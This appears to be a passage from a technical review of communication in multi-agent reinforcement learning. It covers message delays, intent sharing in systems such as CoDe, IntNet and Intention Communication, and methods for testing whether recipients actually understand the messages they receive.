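This explanation fits MAIC best, because withholding a message leaves the recipient's own Q-values unchanged. It also fits NDQ where training has moved the unneeded components close to zero, because those components are then nearly the same in old and new messages. TarMAC withholds nothing, so only a small attention weight can protect its recipients from a stale message. Consistent with this, TarMAC loses the most of the four between three steps and five, and MAIC loses the least. But MAIC won so few games in three of the battles that its results there could not fall much further.

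Delay wouldn't affect a team that ignored its messages. The delay tables don't show which systems still benefited from communication, because they leave out QMIX, whose agents don't exchange messages.

Sparse schemes also send messages when they matter most, and those may be the worst ones to receive late. In the hallway strategy that NDQ learned, agent B waits next to the goal and keeps signalling until agent A reports that it is there too. Suppose every message is delayed by three steps. When A arrives, it has already received B's signal, so it steps into the goal at once. B receives A's message three steps later, after the episode has ended without a reward. If A had announced by step 6 that it would enter at step 9, the two could still have entered together. But B would need to know which step the announcement refers to, and CoDe's fused messages don't preserve that.

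Agents that share a channel can shorten delays by sending fewer messages. Li and colleagues model the channel as a queue, in which each extra message makes others wait. In their system, CAIC, each agent predicts its future trajectory, encodes it as an intent, and adjusts how often it sends messages according to the estimated delay and how much the intent has changed. An agent that keeps to its plan can stay silent without misleading the others. CAIC did better than earlier systems in most of its tests, both with queues and without delay.

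### Do NDQ and TarMAC send suggestions?

Song and colleagues attribute CoDe's lead in the hallway to what the other systems send. They write that systems like NDQ and TarMAC "tend to convey behavioral suggestions to other agents", and that recipients are therefore less clear about the sender's state and intent.

The description fits NDQ's training objective, which rewards messages that carry information about the recipient's action. It fits the messages' content less well, since the number that sensor 3 sent to sensor 1 was as much an observation as a recommendation. MAIC's numerical recommendations match the description more literally.

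TarMAC, by contrast, sends every recipient the same message. A car that sends the same 32 numbers to 19 others can hardly be advising each of them what to do. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction, listing TarMAC with the broadcast schemes, and NDQ and MAIC with those that tailor messages to the recipient's needs. Like nearly every learned message, including CoDe's history summary, TarMAC's messages are trained by gradients from the recipients' decisions, so they contain what has proved useful to recipients.

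The delay results are easier to understand if TarMAC is grouped with CoDe, because both broadcast a description of the sender, while NDQ, MAIC and T2MAC tailor their messages to the recipient. In 1c4z_vs_1ul and 2s3z_vs_1ul, the three systems that tailor their messages won at most 18% of games under any delay, and TarMAC and CoDe won far more. Song and colleagues argue that when agents must explore together, they should describe themselves and let the recipient decide what to do. Their data support that advice for these two battles, but not for 5m_large, where NDQ beat TarMAC under every delay. The advice applies to any description of the sender, which can be an observation as well as an intent.

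The other half of the claim, that recipients of NDQ's and TarMAC's messages understand the sender less clearly, is untested. Song and colleagues measured win rates and decoded CoDe's intents with a network trained alongside the sender. They did not measure how much recipients could infer about a sender's plan, in CoDe or in the other systems.

### Similar intents and complementary roles

CoDe's attention is meant to make agents with similar intents give more weight to each other's messages, which is useful when similar plans can clash. For example, two agents heading for the same goal need each other's messages more than those of a teammate going elsewhere.

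In other tasks, the important teammate is the one with a different job. A striker needs to know when the midfielder will pass, and the Banelings in 1o_10b_vs_1r need the Overseer, which scouts while they attack. Suppose an intent of $(1, 0)$ means scouting and $(0, 1)$ means attacking, $W^Q$ and $W^K$ leave the vectors unchanged, and we skip the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. An attacker's match is 1 with another attacker and 0 with the scout. The softmax then gives the other attacker 73% of the weight and the scout 27%, although only the scout can see the enemy.

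The formula doesn't require this outcome. If training makes $W^K$ swap the two components, the scout gets the 73%. Intent alignment helped most in the Overseer battle, where it added 27 points, so the matrices may well have learned to match complementary roles there. The Banelings might also have gained from following each other. The attention weights would settle the question, but the published results don't include them. The entropy penalty adds a risk because it rewards agents for concentrating on a few teammates even before they have learned which ones matter.

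### Later tests

CoDe did much worse in a comparison by Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*. In the Overseer battle with ten Banelings, it won 33% of games when delays were mostly one or two steps and 25% when they were around four. TGCNet, a system designed for instant communication, won 66% and 45%. In cooperative navigation, CoDe came last or second to last of eight systems at every level of delay.

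Gao and colleagues wrote their own version of CoDe but used the official code for the other systems. They also trained it on delayed channels, unlike the original. Something other than delay seems to have hurt their version, which won only 3% of games in the MMM2 battle with no delay. NDQ, which also builds on QMIX, won 72.5% of MMM2 games in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against CoDe's design, but it shows that CoDe's results are hard to reproduce.

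Gao and colleagues also propose a way to measure what lateness does to a recipient. They compare its action probabilities given the delayed messages with those it would have had if the messages were up to date:

$$\Delta = D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, m^{timely}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, m^{delayed})\big),$$

where $x$ is everything else the recipient knows. If an agent would go left with probability 0.9 after a timely message but 0.5 after the late one, $\Delta$ is 0.37. For CDCMA, their own system, the average rose from 0.02 with short delays to 0.09 with long ones in predator-prey. A low value can also mean that the agent pays little attention to messages, so it has to go together with good performance, as it did for CDCMA.

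CDCMA adds a forecast of the sender's future observations to each message. Removing the forecast hurt performance more than removing any other component. The best forecast length in predator-prey was five steps, equal to the longest possible delay, and results got worse at ten. This supports CoDe's idea that a delayed message should contain information about the future, although CDCMA forecasts what the sender will see rather than what it will do.

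Testing whether intents tolerate delay better than observations requires delaying the two independently. *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated cars at a junction without traffic lights. Connected cars share their positions and speeds, and announce an intent, "stop" or "go", ten times a second. Late or lost position records increased the average crossing time by one to two standard deviations. Delaying the intents by up to 180 milliseconds changed crossing times, collisions and completed trips by no more than about a third of a standard deviation.

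The intents helped, since removing them cut completed trips from 97.5% to 90.8% and raised collisions from 0.1% to 1.2%. But the delays lasted less than two decision steps, and a car has about 40 chances to revise its decision before it reaches the junction. The cars also use position records in every part of their decision, but use intents only to settle conflicts over who goes first. This difference alone could explain why late intents did less harm than late position records, even if both kinds of message went out of date equally fast.

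Recipients can do the forecasting instead of senders. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a module called Herald to agents already trained to communicate over a perfect channel. When a message fails to arrive, Herald predicts it from earlier messages and from those of other teammates. With 90% of messages lost, the average gap between messages from one sender is ten steps, which is longer than the delays in CoDe's tests. Teams with Herald kept 92.1% of their ideal performance in StarCraft, and the senders transmitted nothing extra. So most of what these agents could have announced about their near future was already predictable from what they had sent before.

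## Imagined plans in a grid world and in simulated traffic

In Intention Communication and IntNet, agents send forecasts of their own behaviour. Both systems did far better than their baselines. But each differed from its baselines in more than the forecasts, and those other differences could explain much of the gain.

### A learned bit against a plan

In Intention Communication, from 2025, two agents on a square grid have 200 steps to divide two goals between them, and each sees only two cells around itself. The sender uses a small version of the rollout from Intention Sharing. It encodes its situation as a latent state, a short vector inside its network, and uses a learned model and its own policy to project this vector three steps forward. A second network compresses the result into a message of eight symbols with eight possible values each, or $8 \log_2 8 = 24$ bits. Each agent then chooses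 its move using both agents' plans as input.

In the competing system, Learned Direct Communication (LDC), each agent sends a single bit at every step and learns what the bit should mean from the task reward alone. The table gives success rates.

| Grid | No messages | LDC (1 bit) | Intention Communication (24 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

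The larger grid has about five times as many possible combinations of positions for the two agents. Intention Communication lost 3.4 points there, while LDC lost more than half of its successes.

The task probably doesn't require communication, although the designers believe it does and therefore regard the zeros as expected. If each agent sees the 5×5 patch around it and the goals stay where they are, an agent can inspect every cell of the 15×15 grid by walking along rows 3, 8 and 13. This takes 40 steps, plus at most ten to reach the start. Two silent agents could both do this, then follow a convention, such as agent 1 taking the goal nearer the top, and finish in fewer than 80 steps. The strategy requires memory, which the agents may not have had, since the standard network consisted of two hidden layers with 64 units each. Training found no solution for these silent agents, but a solution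 without messages may still exist.

### What 24 bits can hold

Identifying one cell of the 15×15 grid takes 7.8 bits, so a 24-bit message can identify three. A sender could report its own position and both goals, and its teammate would then know nearly everything that matters without receiving a plan. LDC's one-bit message is too short to identify a goal, though LDC could send a cell's location over eight steps, but only if the recipient remembered the earlier bits.

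The designers also tested LDC with larger messages, varying the number of symbols per step from one to ten and the number of values per symbol from two to 100. Only a single symbol with two or three values reliably reached a success rate above 1%. Every larger message failed, including one of four symbols with 100 values each, which holds 26.6 bits, slightly more than the plan does. Extra capacity therefore can't fully explain Intention Communication's success.

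These failures are mostly evidence about LDC's training, though. Agents with 100 symbols could have matched agents with one bit by using only two of the symbols, but they didn't learn to do this. LDC also failed when agents received absolute grid coordinates instead of relative ones, and it often failed with larger or smaller networks. An extra reward for messages that changed the recipient's value estimate either destabilised training or did nothing. LDC failed again in a version where each agent could see only its teammate's goal, even though a message simply reporting that observation would have been enough. The designers trained on Google Colab, a cloud service, and their limited computing power may have made these problems worse.

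Foerster and colleagues designed DIAL to avoid the difficulty of learning messages from reward alone. The Intention Communication experiments did not include a fairer control, which would use the same compression network and the same 24 bits but compute the message from the sender's current latent state, without a rollout. If that control did equally well, the gain would come from the message's format and training.

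It is also unclear to what extent the plan predicts future states. The designers attribute their result to one part of the network learning how the world changes while the policy learns to act on both agents' plans. But they describe no separate loss that compares the imagined states with what happened next, like the one Intention Sharing uses for its predictors. If reward alone shapes the rollout, the imagined states can be any vectors that help the team, and the rollout just adds a few layers between observation and message. Even an accurate forecast would cover only three moves, which on a 15×15 grid will often show the sender's direction but not which goal it will reach.

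### Messages from a model trained to predict

*Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) does base its messages on a model trained to predict. Each agent has its own world model, a recurrent network that learns to predict the agent's observations and rewards and whether the episode will continue. The agent computes its message from this model's state, so the message can include what the agent has inferred from earlier observations. The agent also uses its own message as one of the inputs for reconstructing its observation, which gives the message a meaning even if the sender earns no reward. Unlike in DIAL, gradients never pass between agents.

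Both test tasks have a stationary agent that sees something a moving agent needs to know. In Observer, the stationary agent sees which cell of a 4×4 grid contains a hidden reward. In CatchApple, it watches an object fall through an 8×8 area with one row hidden. The moving agent has to be in the correct column when the object lands. The scores are averages over the middle half of ten training runs.

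| What the agents exchange | Observer | CatchApple |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| One symbol with 20 values | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Four symbols with 5 values each | 39.9 | 28.5 |
| Raw observations | 53.6 | 38.2 |

Larger messages helped here, although they had made LDC fail. A single symbol with 20 values can already represent all 16 cells in Observer, so the improvement there must have come from four small symbols being easier to learn or use than one large one, rather than from added capacity. Changing only the message format doubled the score, and LDC and Intention Communication also differed in format, among other things.

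An older method that computes messages from the current observation alone, without a world model, scored at most 7.3 in Observer and 5.5 in CatchApple. In Observer, the stationary agent's current observation already contains the answer, so much of Dreamer-CPC's lead there must come from better learning in general rather than from the world model's accumulated history, which Takayama and colleagues emphasise.

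Agents scored highest in both tasks when they shared raw observations, so prediction training did not produce messages better than the observations. The tasks also don't test the sharing of intents, because the sender can't move and has no plan to share. A message in CatchApple could still contain a forecast of where the object will land, but Takayama and colleagues did not analyse the messages' contents.

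### IntNet's two exchanges

IntNet applies forecasting to connected cars that share the road with simulated human drivers. Parada and colleagues first published it in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in March 2025, and a preprint followed in October 2026. An earlier paper, *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023), studied how one vehicle's announced intent can help another in a merging task from highway-env, the driving simulator that IntNet also adapts.

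IntNet's cars exchange information twice. First, each car sends its observation and its current action probabilities. It then predicts its next observation, and its policy turns this prediction into new action probabilities. The car repeats this for $H$ steps and sends the predicted probabilities in the second exchange. Because the first exchange includes current action probabilities, a car doesn't have to guess what its neighbours are about to do, unlike an agent in Intention Sharing.

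The observation predictor has its own loss, which measures its error against the observations recorded in training episodes. Intention Communication appears to lack such a check. Action probabilities are also easier to interpret than a learned vector. If the second number is the probability of braking, it means the same thing in every message, and an undecided car can send 0.5 instead of 1. The car may still act differently once it sees more.

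A scheduler decides which cars receive messages from which others, and graph attention merges the messages that arrive. Parada and colleagues' strongest baseline, MAGIC, has the same two kinds of component but no intents. Niu, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming*, describe how they work. For every pair of agents, MAGIC's scheduler combines features of both agents' encoded messages and outputs $g_{ij}$, which is 1 if agent $i$ is to receive agent $j$'s message and 0 otherwise. The recipient's attention weights are then

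$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k g_{ik}\,e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a learned score for the pair. A blocked message gets a weight of exactly zero, and the others share the full weight between them. In the earlier TarMAC example, the three senders had scores of 2, 0 and 1. If the scheduler blocks the second, the other two get 0.73 and 0.27. In the gated TarMAC of Vijay and colleagues, by contrast, silent senders kept part of the weight.

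The scheduler makes its on-off choices in much the same way as QRC-TSC's gates, so the reward can train it along with everything else, without a separate loss.

In a simulated football task with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, MAGIC scored in 98.2% of episodes with the scheduler and 91.0% without it. The attackers could already see the whole state of the game, so many of the messages the scheduler blocked may have been distractions. Niu and colleagues did not use the scheduler in the traffic junction, where they let all the cars communicate to speed up training. MAGIC's 98.0% success rate at the hard junction therefore can't be used to judge the effect of scheduling.

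IntNet shows that a system can send intents and still communicate sparsely. Its forecast determines what a message contains, and its scheduler limits who receives it. A designer could change either one and keep the other. CAIC also sends intents, but reduces communication by adjusting how often an agent sends them.

### Highway, intersection and merge

Parada and colleagues tested IntNet on a highway with four connected and four human-driven cars, at an intersection with four and two, and in a lane merge with three and two. The table gives the percentage of cars that arrived in 100 test episodes.

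| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 62.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| IC3Net | 59.5 | 70.7 | 10.5 |
| CommNet | 64.1 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 | 75.4 | 66.1 |
| IntNet | 97.1 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

At the intersection, cars using CommNet's averaged messages arrived much less often than cars that did not communicate. In the merge task, the baselines often learned to drive fast and crash. The rewards may have encouraged this, because the collision penalty had a weight of 1 in the merge task and 5 in the other two. IntNet learned to merge safely under the same rewards.

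MAGIC is the system most similar to IntNet that doesn't use intents, and IntNet beat it by 14 to 27 points. This suggests that intents help, but forecasts aren't the only difference between the two systems. IntNet's cars also share their current action probabilities and communicate a second time. A second round of messages also helped TarMAC, which used no forecasts.

No ablation removes IntNet's exchange of intents. Parada and colleagues chose a horizon of two steps after testing one to six in the lane merge, but every version in that test sent a forecast. To measure what the forecast contributes, agents could resend their current action probabilities in the second exchange instead of the predicted ones.

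It is also unclear from the intersection results what the cars gained. In a separate test with two to ten connected cars, the difference in collisions between IntNet and IC3Net grew with the number of cars.

| Connected cars | IntNet, collisions | IC3Net, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 15.4% |

With four cars, both systems had few collisions in the collision test, but 10% of IntNet's cars and 29% of IC3Net's failed to arrive in the main test. If the two set-ups were similar, most of those cars ran out of time, since an episode at the intersection lasted only 15 steps. IntNet's main advantage with four cars would then be that its cars crossed faster, and it would be safer only in heavier traffic. The collision test didn't include MAGIC, so it can't show whether the intents were responsible.

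### What the scheduler saved

Parada and colleagues removed only the scheduler, in a test at an intersection with only connected cars. Without the scheduler, every car communicated with all the others in range, and 86.3% of episodes succeeded. With it, the cars used 41% of the possible links on average, and 88.2% of episodes succeeded. This difference is well within the variation between tests, so the scheduler removed 59% of the links without measurably reducing success.

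As the cars left the intersection, the remaining links were mostly among the four cars still inside it. A fixed rule against messaging cars that have already crossed would achieve some of the same saving, but Parada and colleagues did not compare the scheduler with such a rule.

The 41% may also leave out some communication. MAGIC's scheduler needs features from every agent's encoded message before it can decide which links to open. If IntNet's scheduler works the same way, the cars must first send that information to each other or to a central computer, and the count of open links doesn't include it. The leader-follower forest has a similar hidden overhead. This overhead matters less if the scheduler needs only a few numbers per car and the messages themselves are long. IntNet's forecasts are short, with one probability per action for each of two steps, so the scheduler can probably reduce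 communication most in the first exchange, where the cars send their observations.

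## Testing whether the recipient understands an intent

Sending intents can raise a team's score even if no recipient understands them. IntNet's cars may have benefited from a second round of messages, and the agents in Intention Communication may have benefited from an easier message format. The score doesn't separately measure whether the message predicts what the sender does next, whether the recipient can recover that prediction, and whether the recipient acts on it.

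Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, use "positive signaling" to mean that messages depend statistically on the sender's observations or actions, and "positive listening" to mean that the recipient's behaviour changes with the messages it receives. Positive signaling can occur without positive listening, because a message may predict the sender's action in a code that the recipient cannot read, or repeat something the recipient already knows.

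### A measure for each question

Let $m$ be the message from sender $i$ and $a_i$ the sender's next action. A decoder, which is a network trained to predict $a_i$ from $m$, gives probability $\hat p(a_i \mid m)$ to the action the sender takes. The prediction error is the average of $-\log \hat p(a_i \mid m)$. A related measure, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between $m$ and $a_i$.

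What the recipient could learn from the message is its uncertainty about the sender's action before reading it, minus its uncertainty afterwards:

$$I(A_i; M \mid o_j) = \mathcal{H}(A_i \mid o_j) - \mathcal{H}(A_i \mid o_j, M).$$

To estimate this, researchers can train one decoder on $o_j$ alone and another on both $o_j$ and the message, then compare their errors. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Conditional probing* (2021) to study the internal representations of language models.

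Gao and colleagues' measure of lateness can also measure the recipient's response to replacement messages that are not delayed. It is again the divergence between the recipient's action probabilities, here after message $m$ and after any replacement $m'$, with everything else unchanged. If the recipient goes left with probability 0.9 after $m$ and 0.2 after $m'$, the divergence is 1.15. Any value above zero counts as positive listening, even if the recipient responds in the wrong way, and *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this "a relatively weak demand". A recipient that understands an intent should change to an action that suits the sender's new plan.

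### A perfect prediction that adds nothing

Suppose a lamp is red half the time and green the other half. The sender goes north on red and south on green, and always announces its direction correctly. The table shows how well an ideal decoder could guess the sender's direction from the recipient's position.

| What the recipient sees | Correct without the message | Correct with the message | Information added |
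|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| The lamp, in the wrong colour a fifth of the time | 80% | 100% | 0.72 bits |
| No lamp | 50% | 100% | 1 bit |

The message predicts the sender's action perfectly in all three rows, so speaker consistency is 1 bit, the maximum. But in the first row the recipient could do just as well without the message. In the last row the message contains everything the recipient needs, though the recipient may still ignore it.

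Lowe and colleagues found a result close to the first row in trained agents. Two agents played a one-round game with random payoffs that both could see. They took turns sending one symbol each, then acted at the same time. Each agent had its own payoffs, so the game was not a Dec-POMDP. The table shows speaker consistency, measured with natural logarithms.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
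|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols replace all received messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages predicted the senders' actions about as well when no agent could receive them, and the agents earned about the same reward. The likely cause is that each agent computed its message and action from the same internal layers. Training made those layers separate situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output varied with the action. TarMAC also computes both from one hidden state, so a correlation between its messages and the sender's next action would be weak evidence that agents were communicating intents. The same applies to Bokade and colleagues' plot of traffic signals' messages against their green phases.

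Changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. A decoder could predict the opponent's action almost as well without the message, because the action was mostly predictable from the visible payoffs.

A recipient can also use messages without its actions correlating with them. Suppose two agents must choose the same door in half of all episodes and different doors in the other half, and the recipient can see which rule applies. After hearing "north", it goes north half the time and south half the time. Averaged over all episodes, its actions look independent of the messages, even though it responds correctly to every one. Lowe and colleagues use a similar example to criticise instantaneous coordination, a measure that averages in this way. Changing the message while keeping the recipient's observation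 fixed avoids the problem.

### What decoding can establish

Mutual information measures what a reader could learn from a message with unlimited effort. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, although a reader without the key learns nothing. A decoder has limited power, so its accuracy depends on how easy the message is to read. But a decoder much more powerful than the recipient's network can find information that the recipient could not.

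The decoder should also receive nothing that the recipient lacks. CoDe's decoder fails this requirement, since it has the sender's history and later observations.

Even a fair decoder has an advantage over the recipient because it is trained with the sender's true actions as labels. It shows what the recipient could learn to read, which may be more than it has learned. Decoding the sender's action from the recipient's hidden state, with and without the message, is a closer test of understanding. Lowe and colleagues also did this, and again the message made little difference. Even if the hidden state contains the information, the recipient may not use it to choose an action.

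The difficulty of the prediction matters as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a decoder's score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that all available information allows. For intents, the floor could be what the recipient's observation predicts, and the useful quantity is

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

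Suppose a decoder predicts the sender's next action with 80% accuracy, where the floor is 50% and the ceiling is 90%. For the action five steps ahead, its accuracy is 65%, with the same floor and a ceiling of 70%. In both cases, the decoder recovers 75% of what the message could add. The later action is harder to predict, but the message is no worse. Garg found this pattern in a network that combined statistical studies. When the data changed, a decoder's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share it recovered rose from 78% to 82%.

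### Silencing and swapping messages

The simplest test of how much trained agents rely on their messages is to replace the messages with zeros. Lowe and colleagues warn that the team may then fail even if the messages contained nothing useful, because neural networks can perform badly on inputs they never received in training. This may have contributed to NDQ's losses when Yuan and colleagues cut its messages. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second team without a channel, which measures how much a team gains from having one. But the second team may learn a convention that replaces the messages, so equal scores would not show that the first team ignored its messages.

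Replacing messages with a constant disrupts agents less if the constant is a message they normally use. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), which introduced Intention Communication, replaced LDC's learned bit with a constant 0 on a small, fully visible grid, and success fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. Since 0 was already one of the two possible messages, the test changed only the messages that would have been 1.

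Another test swaps in a real message from a different episode or teammate, which keeps the values realistic. When Vyaltsev and colleagues shuffled DMM's messages among agents, success fell sharply in large teams. Researchers can combine swapping with silencing to separate the effect of receiving any message from the effect of its content:

$$U_{real} - U_{none} = (U_{swapped} - U_{none}) + (U_{real} - U_{swapped}),$$

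where $U$ is the team's score.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied this to language-model agents that pass each other internal states instead of text. On one set of arithmetic problems, messages lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1.0 point, but messages from a different problem lowered it by 6.2, so the right content made a difference of 5.2 points. On harder mathematics problems, messages raised the same model's accuracy by 15.0 points, and 8.3 points of that gain remained when the message came from another problem. Silencing alone would have made the messages seem almost irrelevant in the first test and their content seem responsible for the whole gain in the second. The harder test used only 60 problems, so the exact share of the gain due to content is uncertain.

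Zhang and Emu also had the recipient generate its own message with the same amount of computation, much as Kim and colleagues tested private forecasts. In the arithmetic test, the right content helped, but the sender's messages did no better than the recipient's own, so the recipient didn't need another agent to supply that content.

Swapping messages also has a drawback. If a car receives a message that another car will wait when that car is about to move, the false message can cause a crash that silence would have avoided. The fall in score then shows that the recipient relied on the message, but exaggerates how much the true message helped. A more precise test would swap messages between episodes in which the recipient sees the same thing but the sender has different plans. If two agents must go to different goals, a recipient that receives "A" instead of "B" as the sender's goal should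 switch its own from A to B.

### Reward without a common code

Pairing agents from separately trained teams tests whether they use the same code. Failure doesn't show that the original teammates misunderstood each other, because two teams can learn different codes that work equally well. The new partners may also fail to coordinate for reasons unrelated to messages, such as different conventions about who goes first.

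Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Successful Misunderstandings* that agents can lack a common code even with the partners they trained with. In their game, the sender sees a red or green state and sends a signal, and the recipient opens or closes a switch. Both get a reward of 1 if the action is right for the state and −1 otherwise. The sender never sees the action, the recipient never sees the state, and neither knows which action is right for which state. Agents play both roles and learn to favour signals that led to reward.

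Suppose red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. Agent 1 sends "a" for red and "b" for green, while agent 2 sends "b" for red and "a" for green. Each reads the other's messages correctly, so they succeed every time. But if agent 1 received its own "a", it would close the switch, even though it sends "a" when the switch should open.

Kondylidis and colleagues say that the sender's intent is met if the sender would have responded to the signal as the recipient did. Intent in this sense is closer to a recommendation than to an announcement of the sender's own plan. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds before a change in partners and 10,000 after.

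| Experiment | Reward before | Intent met before | Reward after | Intent met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, then a third joins | 1.00 | 49% | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three agents in all pairings, then a fourth joins | 0.99 | 98% | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three agents with one pair kept apart, then all pairings | 0.99 | 50% | 0.71 | 69% |

The 49% average combines two very different outcomes. The sender's intent was almost always met in about 40% of the two-agent runs and almost never met in another 40%, yet the reward was perfect in both cases. After the third agent joined, the average reward was 0.80, which still meant success in nine rounds out of ten, but teams without a common code did much worse.

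Three agents that all interact avoid the problem because each reads a signal in only one way. If agents 1 and 2 both send to agent 3, they must use the same code, and the same is true of every other pair. If agents 1 and 2 never interact, agent 3 can use one code to send and another to receive. Adding a fourth agent did not prevent this when the agents were split into two groups and could play only with the other group.

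Whether these agents misunderstand each other is debatable, since the recipient always does what the state requires. They also choose actions from the signal alone, whereas a newcomer that knew the sender's identity could learn a separate code for each partner. Training one network for all agents also avoids the problem, because every agent then sends and reads signals by the same rules. A mismatch still matters if an agent assumes that others read signals as it does. Agent 1 would then wrongly conclude from its successes with agent 2 that red requires closing the switch.

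Language-model agents can also misread ordinary text. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) define this risk as the probability that a particular recipient infers a different task from the one the sender intended, so it depends on both the message and the recipient. They sent 6,629 questions to five models and asked each model to pick the intended task from a short list. The models' error rates on the same messages ranged from 1.7% to 10.7%. In a separate test, rewriting messages to reduce the predicted risk cut the average error from 4.16% to 2.31%. Most of this improvement came from stating what kind of answer the sender wanted, which helped every recipient. Knowing which model would receive the message helped almost no further. The multiple-choice test may exaggerate the differences between models, because most of the worst model's excess errors occurred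 when the intended task was last on the list. Even when the intended task came first or second, though, the highest error rate was 3.8 times the lowest. Choosing a task from a list may also differ from how a model interprets the message while doing the task.

### Training messages to reveal the sender's action

Designers can train agents to send readable messages instead of testing the messages after training. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2025) does this with MCS, a system that learns several tasks at once. Each agent turns its observation into a message of ten numbers, and a learned mask removes messages with low importance scores. During training only, a decoder tries to predict the senders' actions from the messages, and its prediction errors are used to update the network that produces the messages.

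As in NDQ, the training target is a lower bound on mutual information, but with the senders' actions instead of the recipient's:

$$I(A; M) \ge \mathcal{H}(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(A \mid M)\big],$$

where $q$ is the decoder. If a sender chooses equally among four actions, $\mathcal{H}(A)$ is 1.39. A decoder that always gives the right action a probability of 0.8 then guarantees at least 1.16 of the possible 1.39.

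Unlike ATOC, MCS trains each message to predict the action the sender takes after receiving its teammates' messages. Its decoder, unlike CoDe's, uses only the messages.

However, the decoder doesn't account for what the recipient already sees. In the lamp example, the message would earn full credit even when the recipient could see the lamp. If the decoder also received the recipient's observation, training would reward only what the message added to that observation.

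MCS won 92% of games on average in one series of StarCraft battles, where the next best system won 55%. In another series it tied at 69% with DT2GS, a system whose agents don't communicate. MAIC averaged no more than 6% in any series, far below its results elsewhere, so comparing MCS with it is not very informative.

The ablation is more relevant. Removing either the decoder or the mask slowed learning or lowered win rates, and removing both lowered win rates significantly in all five series of tasks. Zhu and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without final scores, so it is hard to say how much the decoder alone contributed. They also do not report how accurately the decoder predicted actions.

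Training with the decoder therefore seems to help, but this may be because predicting actions teaches the message network useful features sooner, rather than because recipients understand intents better. To help separate these explanations, one could measure the decoder's accuracy on new episodes, then alter the messages to see whether recipients respond.

Senders may also need training to make readable messages useful. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) trains a sender to describe how its environment behaves and to influence the recipient's choices. Removing the reward for influence slowed learning and lowered final performance in some tasks, even though the sender still learned to describe the environment.
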